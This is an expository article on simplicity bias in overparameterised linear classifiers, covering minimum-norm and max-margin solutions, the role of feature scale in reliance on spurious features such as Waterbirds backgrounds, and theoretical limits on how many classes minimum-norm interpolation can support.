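# Simplicity bias and spurious features in minimum-norm multiclass classification

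## Models that can fit their training data in many ways

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to rely on the features of its data that are easiest for it to use. It matters most for models with more adjustable parameters than training examples, such as large neural networks. These models can fit their training labels in infinitely many ways, which may give completely different predictions on new inputs, and the training procedure determines which one is learned. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard image networks could fit a training set perfectly even when its labels were random. Such networks could therefore also fit real labels without learning anything that helps with new images, yet networks of the same kind trained on real labels predict unseen images quite well.

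Theorists have studied the question mostly in linear classifiers, because they can write the result of training as a formula. The formula shows that the trained classifier tends to rely on features with a large scale, which sometimes carry a pattern that holds only in the training data.

### Scores, labels and exact fits

A linear classifier sorts inputs into k classes. Each input is a list of d numbers, its features, and the classifier has a list of d coefficients for each class. It scores an input for a class by multiplying each feature by the matching coefficient and adding up the products, then predicts the class with the largest score. The prediction depends only on how the scores rank, so scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same prediction as 40, 3 and 1.

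Training needs target scores to aim at. The usual scheme, one-hot coding, sets a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class, so that with three classes an example of the second class has the targets (0, 1, 0). Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, also subtract 1/k from every target. The targets of each example then sum to zero, and the gap between right and wrong classes is still 1. With either coding, an exact fit means solving k separate problems that share the same inputs. For each class one looks for coefficients f with

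Xf = y,

where X is a table with one row for each of the n training examples and one column for each feature, and y lists the n targets for that class.

A linear model is overparameterised when it has more features (d) than training examples (n), which leaves fewer equations than unknowns. If no training example is a linear combination of the others, the equations have solutions for any targets, even random ones, and the solutions form a flat set with d − n dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the coefficients can move in 9,000 independent directions without changing any training score.

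The smallest case has one training example with two features, (2, 1), and a target of 1, so the coefficients only have to satisfy 2f₁ + f₂ = 1. The coefficients (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, 21) all do. On a new input (0, 1), these three exact fits give scores of 0, 1 and 21, and the training data does not determine which is right. One can even build a bad fit on purpose. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* notes that a model with enough freedom can match every training label and also match random labels on the test set.

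### The minimum-norm interpolator

One candidate stands out mathematically. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As a problem, it reads:

minimise f₁² + f₂² + … + f_d² subject to Xf = y.

In the small case, the minimum-norm fit is (0.4, 0.2), whose squares sum to 0.2. The sum is 0.25 for the fit (0.5, 0) and 1 for the fit (0, 1).

To find the answer in general, take any exact fit and split it into a combination of the training examples plus a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder adds nothing to any training score. It does add its own squared length to the total, by Pythagoras. The fit (0, 1), for instance, is (0.4, 0.2) plus a remainder of (−0.4, 0.8), which scores zero on the training example and accounts for 0.8 of the total of 1. The smallest fit therefore has no remainder at all. It has the form f = Xᵀα, with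 one number in α for each training example, and putting this into Xf = y gives XXᵀα = y. The table XXᵀ has only n rows and n columns and holds the inner products between training examples. Inverting it yields the closed form:

f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Ordinary training leads to this formula even when the loss has no penalty on large coefficients. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly changes the coefficients in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is the squared gap between score and target, each step adds a multiple of each training example to the coefficients, with larger multiples where the error is larger. Coefficients that start at zero therefore remain a combination of training examples, and the only exact fit of that form is the minimum-norm one. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) add in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, that the step size does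 not affect which solution gradient descent reaches, as long as it converges. The starting point does affect it, because gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to where it began. Researchers call a preference that comes from the procedure rather than the loss an implicit bias.

A smaller norm does not guarantee fewer test errors, though. The 2016 study applied a kernel version of the formula, in which a similarity function between images replaces XXᵀ, to the MNIST handwritten digits. The exact fit misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform lowered the error rate to 0.6% but raised the norm of the fit from about 220 to 390. The norm ranks exact fits that use the same set of features, but it is a poor guide to which set to use.

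### The max-margin classifier

Squared loss penalises a classifier's score for being too far on the correct side, but it did about as well as the usual alternatives in experiments from 2002 and 2021 cited by Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. Most classifiers still train on the logistic loss, or on cross-entropy, its version for many classes. These losses keep falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others.

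That changes the solution gradient descent approaches. Training data are separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly, which is the case whenever an exact fit exists. Doubling every coefficient of such a classifier always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite set of coefficients is best and the norm grows without limit. The direction of the coefficients still converges, and the predicted class depends only on that direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier. Their proof relies on the exponential shape of the loss, which makes an example's influence on the coefficients shrink exponentially as its margin grows. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins have any influence.

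The margin of an example is the score of the right class minus the score of its closest rival. The max-margin classifier is the linear model with the smallest sum of squared coefficients that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The minimum-norm interpolator minimises the same sum but must fit the one-hot labels exactly. The right class then scores 1 and the rest score 0, so every training example has a margin of exactly 1, whereas the max-margin classifier can give an easy example a margin of 3 or 30.

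With two classes, one can use a single score and the labels +1 and −1, so the margin is the label times the score. If the training examples are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1, the max-margin classifier has coefficients (1, 0). It ignores the second feature and gives margins of 1 and 3. The minimum-norm interpolator has coefficients (1, −2). Its coefficient on the second feature only changes the second example's score from −3 to −1, to match the label. Fitting the labels exactly can therefore require a feature that isn't needed to classify the examples correctly.

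How much this matters depends on the data. With enough features relative to examples, the max-margin classifier often gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so the two solutions coincide. Muthukumar and colleagues proved this for two classes, and Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021) proved it for more than two in *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*.

There are two reasons to be cautious about treating either solution as the one training finds. First, gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction extremely slowly. According to Soudry and colleagues, the remaining distance typically shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total. Second, the solution can depend on the training method. In a small experiment in the same paper, Adam, a widely used adaptive relative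 of gradient descent, classified all the training data correctly but did not converge to the max-margin classifier. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a method that measures the size of the coefficients differently, and finds that whether it generalises better than gradient descent can depend on how the data are arranged.

### Feature weight, coefficient and contribution

The minimum-norm rule compares fits by the size of their coefficients, which depends on the units of the features. The single training example (2, 1) could have started as (1, 1), with the first feature doubling because someone recorded a length in half-metres instead of metres. This change of units adds no information about the example, but it changes the smallest fit.

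The feature weight is a feature's scale in the input before training, and λ is the square of this weight. The coefficient is the number the model learns for the scaled feature. The contribution is the coefficient times the feature weight, which is how much the score changes when the unscaled feature increases by one unit.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weight | 2 | 1 |
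| Squared feature weight λ | 4 | 1 |
| Coefficient in the minimum-norm fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Contribution | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If both features had kept their original scale, the smallest fit would have been (0.5, 0.5), and the features would have contributed equally. The change of units alone moved most of the score onto the first feature.

Researchers tend to call any of these quantities a "weight". The "weight vector" of Soudry and colleagues holds coefficients. Subramanian and colleagues use "feature weights" to mean scales of the input. When they calculate a test example's score, they convert back to unscaled features, which amounts to counting contributions.

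Real data rarely come with explicit multipliers, but a feature that varies greatly between examples has the same effect as one with a large multiplier. In the model of Subramanian and colleagues, the two descriptions are equivalent, and λ is the variance of the feature. A feature is called favoured if its feature weight is large and unfavoured if the weight is small, whether or not the feature is useful.

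### Core and spurious features

A feature's usefulness depends on how it relates to the label and whether that relation lasts. A core feature's relation to the label holds in training and in later use. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data, but the correlation can vanish or reverse in later use.

The standard illustration is a set of doctored bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird is the core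 feature and the background is the spurious one. Crossing the two bird types with the two backgrounds gives four groups, whose sizes *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training photographs | Background agrees with label? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | yes (majority) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | yes (majority) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | no (minority) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | no (minority) |

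A classifier that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, or 95%. It would get every photograph in the two minority groups wrong. It would be right half the time on the test set, where each type of bird appears equally often over land and water.

Average accuracy can hide such a failure. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for little more than 1% of the average. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier scores zero on this measure. One standard image network, after training, averaged 97.3% on test photographs but scored 60.0% on its worst group. Researchers still test models with Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations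 in Linear Probes* (2026).

Spurious features also occur in data that no one has altered to include them. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers often used words like "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions, so the presence of a negation predicts the label. Dividing the three classes by whether a negation is present gives six groups. The smallest, sentences that do follow and contain a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

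Overparameterisation makes these cases harder to guard against, because a low training error no longer rules out reliance on the background. A model with few features that relied on the background would get the 240 minority photographs wrong during training, which would show up in its training error. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, describe how a larger model can avoid these errors. It can use the background for the majority and fit each exception through noise specific to that picture, which they call memorising. It could equally well fit the whole set mainly through the birds. Both fits have zero training error, but they classify the next gull photographed over a forest differently. Which of the many exact fits does training select, and what happens when the features it relies on are misleading?

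## How the minimum-norm rule divides reliance between features

The minimum-norm fit has the closed form f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which gives the coefficients of all the features. The expression for a single coefficient shows what determines how much the classifier relies on that feature.

Let zⱼ be the list of values that feature j takes across the n training examples before scaling. Scaling multiplies these values by the feature weight √λⱼ, so the coefficient is

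fⱼ = √λⱼ × zⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Scoring a new example multiplies the feature's value by √λⱼ again. The contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature weight, is therefore

cⱼ = λⱼ × zⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

A feature's scale affects its contribution twice, once when the coefficient is learned and once when it is applied. If two features align equally well with the labels, the one with three times the scale contributes nine times as much.

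The other factor, zⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, measures how well the feature aligns with the labels. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, records how similar the training examples are. Its inverse corrects for overlap, so two near-identical examples with the same label count about as much as one. The Gram matrix also contains the feature weights, so a feature's contribution doesn't keep growing in proportion to its λ. For the earlier single training example (2, 1), with λ values of 4 and 1, doubling the larger λ to 8 raises its feature's contribution only from 0.80 to 0.89, because the Gram matrix grows from 5 to 9.

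With several classes, only the targets y change from one class to the next. The prediction depends on the gaps between class scores, and Subramanian and colleagues write the gap between two classes in the same form, with the factor λⱼ in front of each feature. Because the formula is linear in y, each feature contributes to the gap what it would contribute if the model were fitted to the difference between the two classes' targets. This difference is 1 for examples of the first class, −1 for examples of the second and 0 for all others. A favoured feature therefore has the same large multiplier in every comparison between classes, and only its alignment varies.

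### What a contribution costs

The norm can also be written in terms of contributions. Since each coefficient is the contribution divided by the feature weight, the minimum-norm problem becomes:

minimise c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_d²/λ_d subject to c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_d z_d = y.

In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) use this form to explain which patterns a minimum-norm fit can recover. The feature weights λ no longer appear in the constraint and affect only the weighted sum being minimised. A contribution of 1 adds 1/9 to that sum through a feature with λ = 9, but adds 1 through a feature with λ = 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* derives the same weighted sum for the max-margin classifier, with the variance of the training data along each direction in place of λ, so the smaller penalty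 on favoured features is not limited to exact fits.

Doubling a feature's contribution quadruples the amount it adds to the squared norm, so a small contribution adds very little. The minimum-norm fit therefore tends to use a little of every feature that helps to reproduce the labels.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and two features both equal the label in every training example. The favoured feature has λ = 9 and contributes c₁, while the unfavoured one has λ = 1 and contributes c₂. Every training example then gives the same condition, c₁ + c₂ = 1, and the minimum-norm rule chooses the split with the smallest c₁²/9 + c₂². At the minimum, shifting a small amount of contribution from one feature to the other leaves this sum unchanged to first order, which requires c₁/9 = c₂. The favoured feature therefore contributes 0.9 and the unfavoured one 0.1.

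| Fit | Favoured contribution | Unfavoured contribution | Squared norm | Score if the favoured feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured feature only | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | −1 |
| Minimum norm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.8 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Unfavoured feature only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives the score of a test example whose true label is +1 but whose favoured feature is −1. The minimum-norm classifier scores it at −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and misclassifies it. If the unfavoured feature reverses instead, the score is 0.8 and the classification is correct. The outcome thus depends on which feature is the core one, which cannot be determined from the training data.

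A missing feature does less damage than a reversed one. If the favoured feature is 0 in a test example, the score is 0.1, which still has the right sign. But in a model with thousands of other features, their combined effect on the score could easily exceed 0.1 and reverse the sign.

More training data of the same kind would not change the split, because each new example repeats the condition c₁ + c₂ = 1. A single example in which the features disagree would change it. If the favoured feature is wrong and the unfavoured one is right, the example adds the condition −c₁ + c₂ = 1. With just two features, the only exact fit is then c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, whatever the features' scales.

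Feature scale matters only when several classifiers fit the data equally well, which may explain a result that seems to contradict the example. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made one of two informative features much larger than the other and found that linear models showed relatively little bias towards it. They trained on 3,200 examples with 100 input dimensions, and neither feature predicted the label perfectly. In that setting, the data largely determine the best linear classifier, whatever the scale of the features.

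### Many weak features against a strong one

Now let m unfavoured features, each with λ = 1, equal the label in training. The favoured feature contributes 9/(9 + m) and each of the others contributes 1/(9 + m). If only the favoured feature reverses, the score for a +1 example is

(m − 9)/(m + 9).

The score is −0.5 with three unfavoured features, zero with nine, and 0.5 with 27. More than nine weak features together outweigh the strong one, even though it still contributes more than any one of them. The 2019 paper by Muthukumar and colleagues gives the general rule that features which agree on the training data act as a group whose λ is the sum of their separate λ values.

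The same arithmetic can leave a favoured feature with only a small share of the fit, even when it carries the true pattern. In the main example, the features are waves of different frequencies, the training points are evenly spaced, and the true pattern is a constant. With 500 points, a wave that completes 500 cycles has the same value at every point, so it looks constant in training, as do waves with 1,000 cycles, 1,500 cycles and so on. With 11,000 waves, 22 of them, including the true constant, fit the training data equally well. If all 22 have the same λ, the constant contributes only 1/22 of the fit, or 4.5%. To contribute 90%, it would need a λ 189 times that of each of the others. Such matching features appear whenever features far outnumber examples, without anyone adding them on purpose.

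Features can compete in this way even when they are not exact copies of each other. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) studies kernel regression, which includes minimum-norm fitting as a special case. It defines a feature's learnability as the fraction of the pattern that the trained model recovers when the label depends on that feature alone. It proves that for exact fits, the learnabilities of a complete set of uncorrelated features always add up to n, the number of training examples. Raising one feature's λ can increase its own learnability but can only reduce the others.

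Simon and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for each fraction:

λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ),

where κ is the same for every feature and takes whatever value makes the fractions add up to n. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten favoured features with λ = 980 and 10,000 unfavoured features with λ = 1. Then κ is about 109. The model recovers 90% of a pattern carried by a favoured feature, but only 0.9% of one carried by an unfavoured feature. The favoured features take up 9 of the 100 available units between them, and the other 91 are spread so thinly that no unfavoured feature gets a useful amount. It would take about 5,000 examples to raise an unfavoured feature's fraction to one half.

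Minimum-norm fitting spreads reliance across features rather than selecting among them. An unfavoured feature that helps to fit the labels usually receives some reliance, but possibly too little to affect any prediction.

### Selecting features instead of sharing

The minimum ℓ1-norm fit would divide reliance between features differently, because it minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. A contribution cⱼ then adds |cⱼ|/√λⱼ to the sum. This amount is proportional to the contribution's size rather than to its square, so it is no longer true that a small contribution adds almost nothing.

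In the two-feature example, each unit of contribution adds 1/3 to the ℓ1 norm through the favoured feature and 1 through the unfavoured one. The ℓ1 rule therefore relies entirely on the favoured feature, which gives a norm of 1/3, compared with 0.4 for the 0.9 and 0.1 split. Adding copies of the unfavoured feature doesn't change this solution, because each copy still adds 1 per unit. With 27 copies, the score after the favoured feature reverses is 0.5 under the minimum-norm rule and −1 under the ℓ1 rule.

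Rules between these two cases minimise the sum of |fⱼ|ᵖ for some p between 1 and 2. When features agree in training, each one's contribution is proportional to its feature weight raised to the power p/(p − 1). With feature weights of 3 and 1, the split is 9 to 1 at p = 2, 27 to 1 at p = 1.5 and 177,147 to 1 at p = 1.1.

Relying on a few features helps when those features carry the true pattern, but it makes random errors in the labels more harmful. An exact fit must also reproduce these errors. The minimum-norm rule can spread them over thousands of features, where they largely average out, but Muthukumar and colleagues show that ℓ1 fits lack this protection. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the intermediate rules, where a stronger preference for sparse fits aligns them better with the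 true signal but increases the damage from fitted noise. Neither the minimum-norm rule nor the ℓ1 rule protects against a spurious feature that is favoured and always right in training.

### Favoured, simple, predictive and core

Discussions of simplicity bias often fail to distinguish between favoured, core, simple and predictive features. A feature is simple, in the everyday sense, if a short rule computes it from the input, and predictive if it agrees with the label in the training data.

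An experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) helps to separate a feature's simplicity from its size. The researchers added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could learn either to recognise the handwriting or to check ten positions for a bright pixel. They then tested it on images that carried the pixel of a different digit. After ordinary gradient training, the network followed the handwriting, which covers many pixels, more often than the single added pixel, although the pixel rule is much simpler.

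When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, the ordinary network did worse on plain digits than one trained with Muon, a newer method that learns strong and weak features at a similar pace. They attribute this reversal to the pixel becoming the dominant feature. The rule for reading the pixel was as simple as before, and only the pixel's scale had changed.

The table sets out the properties of these features, along with a hypothetical one: the exposure of photographs taken in randomly varying light.

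| Feature | Favoured | Simple | Predictive in training | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker pixel at its original intensity | no | yes | yes | no |
| Marker pixel, much brighter | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Handwriting, with the original pixel | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Handwriting, with the brighter pixel | no | no | yes | yes |
| Random exposure | yes | yes | no | no |

For each pair of properties, at least one row shows a feature that has one but not the other. The only link by definition is that a core feature must have some relation to the label in training.

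Only two of the four appear in the contribution formula. The factor λⱼ expresses how favoured the feature is, and the alignment factor depends on how well the feature predicts the training labels. A large scale alone does not guarantee a large contribution. For example, exposure might be high for half of each class and low for the other half, while a second feature equals the label. The only exact fit from those two features then gives exposure a contribution of zero, whatever its λ.

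A feature's large scale can make up for its weaker prediction of the label. Hermann and colleagues gave neural networks one feature that matched the label 90% of the time and another that matched it 85% of the time but was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the larger feature more than an optimal classifier would. Scale and predictive power can also be hard to measure separately in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of how available a shortcut is to a network rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

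### Is large variance a kind of simplicity?

Research on linear models usually defines simplicity by variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* measures it with the Rayleigh quotient,

fᵀΣf / fᵀf,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scaled training features. The numerator is the variance of the classifier's scores on the training data and the denominator is the sum of its squared coefficients. A high quotient means that small coefficients produce widely varying scores, which is possible only along directions in which the data vary a lot. The paper calls one classifier simpler than another if its quotient is higher.

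Among exact fits, this measure gives no information beyond the norm. All exact fits produce the same training scores, so the numerator is the same and the fit with the smallest norm has the highest quotient. The minimum-norm rule therefore picks the simplest exact fit by definition. In the two-feature example, with labels split evenly between +1 and −1, the quotient is 10 for the minimum-norm fit, 9 for the favoured feature alone and 1 for the unfavoured feature alone. The quotient is more informative for classifiers that are not exact fits, because their training scores can differ.

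The paper computes the quotient for linear classifiers trained on the internal representations of neural networks. On Waterbirds, MultiNLI and a set of celebrity portraits, the classifiers relied heavily on the directions of largest variance. Whitening, a preprocessing step that equalises the variances, reduced this reliance on all three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly on the two image datasets but not on MultiNLI. The quotient therefore measures reliance on high-variance directions, which may or may not be spurious.

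Such directions can arguably be called simple because gradient descent learns them faster. But how fast it learns them depends on the units of measurement. The earlier switch from metres to half-metres quadruples a feature's variance without making any pattern simpler.

Other definitions of simplicity avoid this problem. For example, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines simplicity by the length of a rule's description, so a rule that checks one pixel would count as equally simple at any brightness. In this account, a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once there is enough data for the better predictions to justify the longer description.

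Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that description length has a similar weakness because it depends on the language of the description. They object more broadly to inferring that a model is likely to predict well because it is simple. Classical learning theory proves that limiting a learner to a simple class of models keeps its test error close to its training error. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model, whether simplicity means a low norm, smoothness or a short description. Some error bounds involve the norm of the trained model, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds use the norm to define a class of models and are typically too loose to be informative about models that fit the training data exactly.

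Their objection is especially strong for minimum-norm classifiers, whose predictions can change with the units of the features. Preferring a low norm is good only if the features that matter for the task also have large scales, and calling a low-norm classifier "simple" does not guarantee that they do.

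## How many classes the data can support

Adding classes without adding examples leaves fewer examples of each class. Subramanian and colleagues calculated that, for the minimum-norm interpolator with k classes, survival (the part of the true feature's signal that remains in the classifier) falls by a factor of k, while contamination (the typical disturbance that all other features add to a test score) falls only by a factor of √k. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore falls by a factor of √k, and with enough classes the signal is lost.

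Theorists have worked out where this happens in the bi-level model, where a few favoured features share one large weight and all the others share a small one. Before scaling, the features are independent Gaussian variables. The first k features are all favoured, and each represents one class. An example belongs to the class whose feature has the largest value.

### The threshold

The model describes problems whose sizes grow as powers of n, the number of training examples:

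| Quantity | Size | Value for n = 10,000, p = 2, r = 0.5, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, d | n^p | 100 million |
| Favoured features, s | n^r | 100 |
| Favoured features' share of the total variance | n^(−q) | 0.06% |
| λ of each favoured feature | n^(p − q − r) | 631 |
| λ of each unfavoured feature | about 1 | about 1 |
| Classes, k | n^t | depends on t |

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, proved that as n grows, the error rate of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to 0 if t is below the following threshold and to 1 if t is above it:

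min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2·max(1, q + r)}.

For the values in the table, the threshold is 0.4, which gives about 40 classes (10,000 to the power 0.4). Above the threshold, a classifier ends up about as bad as random guessing, whose error rate also tends to 1 as the number of classes grows.

The formula is easier to read as three conditions on ordinary quantities, all of which must hold by a comfortable margin. Here λ is the value for the favoured features.

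| Condition on t | In ordinary quantities | Source of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| t < 1 − r | n/k > s | Other favoured features |
| t < p + 1 − 2(q + r) | n/k > d/λ² | Unfavoured features, when λ is below d/n |
| t < p − 1 | n × k < d | Unfavoured features, when λ is above d/n |

The condition n/k > s requires more examples per class than there are favoured features. Otherwise, some favoured features unrelated to a class will match its few examples by chance. Wu and Sahai also interpret the condition as a limit on the number of coefficients the classifier has to learn. It needs one for each favoured feature in each class, or k × s in total, which must be less than n. They call such a problem "effectively underparameterized", even though the full model has far more features than examples.

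The other two conditions limit the combined disturbance from the unfavoured features. Increasing λ helps the true feature stand out from them only until λ reaches about d/n. Beyond that point, the fit already recovers nearly all of the labels' signal about the feature, so favouring it more has almost no effect. The disturbance remains because no combination of favoured features reproduces labels of 0 and 1 exactly. The unfavoured features make up the difference on every training example, and the condition n × k < d keeps their total effect small.

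### From two classes to many

The first results of this kind covered two classes. Muthukumar and colleagues compared classification with regression, which predicts a number rather than a category. They found that the same minimum-norm solution can succeed at both tasks, succeed only at classification, or fail at both. In the bi-level model, regression works if q + r is below 1, so λ must exceed d/n. Two-class classification works if q + r is below (p + 1)/2, so λ only has to exceed the square root of d/n. With 100 million features and 10,000 examples, λ must exceed 10,000 for regression but only 100 for classification.

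The gap arises because a classifier can shrink all its scores without changing their order. Suppose the target is the value of one favoured feature with λ = 631. Simon and colleagues' approximate formula for learnability, λ/(λ + κ), gives about 6%, because κ is close to d/n. The fitted model therefore predicts about 0.06 when the true value is 1, which is hardly better than always predicting zero. But the other features add a disturbance of only about 0.012, so the prediction usually has the right sign.

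Training on the sign alone leaves slightly less signal, about 0.05, or four times the disturbance. As both parts of the score are Gaussian, the share of correct signs is

1/2 + arctan(ratio)/π,

which is 92% for a ratio of 4. Regression requires the survival to approach 1, whereas classification only requires it to be much larger than the contamination.

Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to more than two classes, but kept the number of classes, k, fixed as the data grew. They treated the prediction as a set of pairwise comparisons, in which the true class must score higher than every other class. Because the number of comparisons was fixed, they did not need to know exactly how survival and contamination depend on k.

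Subramanian and colleagues let the number of classes grow with n. They proved that the error tends to 0 in part of the range where regression fails, but their proof also required t to be below both p − 2 and 2q + r − 2. At p = 2, the first bound rules out any growth in the number of classes. They conjectured that these requirements came from the proof and not from the classifier.

The analysis was difficult because the labels depend on all k class features at once, and these features also enter the Gram matrix, XXᵀ. The 2022 proof allowed for the worst possible dependence between the labels and the Gram matrix, which made one bound on the disturbance too large by a factor of about √n. Wu and Sahai first separated the class features from the rest of the Gram matrix. They then proved a sharper inequality that uses the sparsity of the labels, since a comparison between two classes involves only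 about 2n/k of the n examples.

They also had to prove that the classifier fails above the threshold. Their 2023 work had established an error rate of at least one half there, but only where regression fails. Once the signal is lost, the true class still beats any single rival about half the time, but it has to beat all k − 1 of them. These comparisons are correlated, but weakly enough that when k is large, at least one rival almost always beats the true class.

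The conjecture that Subramanian and colleagues first published had p + 1 − 2(q + r) without the maximum, so it lacked the theorem's condition t < p − 1. The difference matters only where regression works, and there the original formula allowed too many classes.

### How feature weights move the limit

The table below keeps p = 2, r = 0.5 and n = 10,000 and varies only q. As q increases, the favoured features account for less of the total variance. The recovery column uses the approximate formula again, and the last column is n raised to the power of the threshold.

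| q | λ of favoured features | Share of a favoured pattern recovered in regression | Class limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63,000 | 86% | 100 |
| 0.65 | 2,500 | 20% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 6% | 40 |
| 0.95 | 158 | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 0.4% | below 1 |

Raising q from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 and the limit from about 40 classes to two or three, although the feature weight, √λ, only halves, from about 25 to 12.6. In this range the limit is λ²n/d, which is proportional to the fourth power of the feature weight, so halving the weight divides the limit by 16. Above about λ = 1,000, the limit stays at 100 because the other favoured features become the main source of disturbance.

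The theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity and ignores constant factors and logarithms, which can easily change a limit of 2.5 to 1 or 10, so these figures are not predictions for a dataset of 10,000 examples. The change from success to failure is also gradual. When unfavoured features are the main problem, the ratio of survival to contamination is roughly the square root of the class limit divided by the number of classes. With a limit of 40 and six classes, the ratio is about 2.6. The true class then has to score higher than five others, some of them close, so errors would still be common. If the whole problem grew with t fixed at 0.2, which corresponds to about six classes at n = 10,000, the ratio would grow only as n^0.1, so a thousand times as many examples would only double it.

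Adding features does not always help, even though the threshold rises with p. Because q fixes the favoured features' share of the total variance, raising p also raises their λ. Adding unfavoured features while λ stays fixed lowers the limit λ²n/d. It increases the number of classes the data can support only when λ is already above d/n and n × k < d is the binding condition.

### More examples for more classes

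Collecting more data for an existing problem, unlike moving along the growing sequence in the theorem, leaves the features and their weights unchanged. Two of the three conditions then depend only on n/k, the number of examples per class. With λ = 631 and 100 million features, n/k must exceed about 250 to overcome the unfavoured features and 100 to overcome the other favoured ones. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples therefore raises the limit from about 40 classes to 80.

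Subramanian and colleagues made the same point starting from a two-class problem that the interpolator can solve. If the number of classes grows by a factor of k and the number of examples grows with it, the interpolator can still solve the problem. They found this somewhat surprising, because more data makes a model less overparameterised, which can increase its error. In their setting, the extra examples of each class make up for this.

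More data can offset more classes only within two limits. Each class needs its own favoured feature, so k cannot exceed s. The number of features must also stay well above the number of examples times the number of classes. Subramanian and colleagues derived this second limit from their conjecture as t < p − 1, with t and p still defined relative to the original n. Applying the proved theorem to the same growing dataset gives the stricter limit t < (p − 1)/2. With 10,000 original examples and 100 million features, k times the data can therefore offset k classes only up to about k = 100, or a million examples. Adding more examples beyond that without adding features would lower the class limit.

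### Averaging the examples of each class

Wu and Sahai compared the interpolator with a much simpler classifier that isn't fitted to reproduce the labels. It uses the average of each class's training examples as the coefficients for that class, and assigns a test example to the class whose average has the largest inner product with it.

One can estimate when this works by comparing the parts of a test score, leaving out constants and logarithms:

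- The true class feature contributes about λ.
- The other favoured features add a disturbance of about λ√(sk/n), because averaging n/k examples shrinks their random values by √(n/k).
- The unfavoured features add about √(dk/n).

For the averaging classifier, the true feature dominates if n/k exceeds both s and d/λ². The interpolator shares these conditions but also requires n × k < d. The averaging classifier does not have to match labels of 0 and 1 exactly, so it does not need the unfavoured features to correct the remaining error. Its signal also keeps growing with λ, whereas the interpolator's levels off.

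The two classifiers have the same threshold wherever regression fails. Where regression works, averaging can handle more classes if p is below 2 − r, that is, when the model is only moderately overparameterised. In Wu and Sahai's example, with p = 1.1, r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 for the interpolator and 0.5 for averaging. At n = 10,000, these thresholds correspond to about 2.5 and 100 classes. The result for averaging comes from a heuristic calculation, although Wu and Sahai expect that their methods would yield a full proof.

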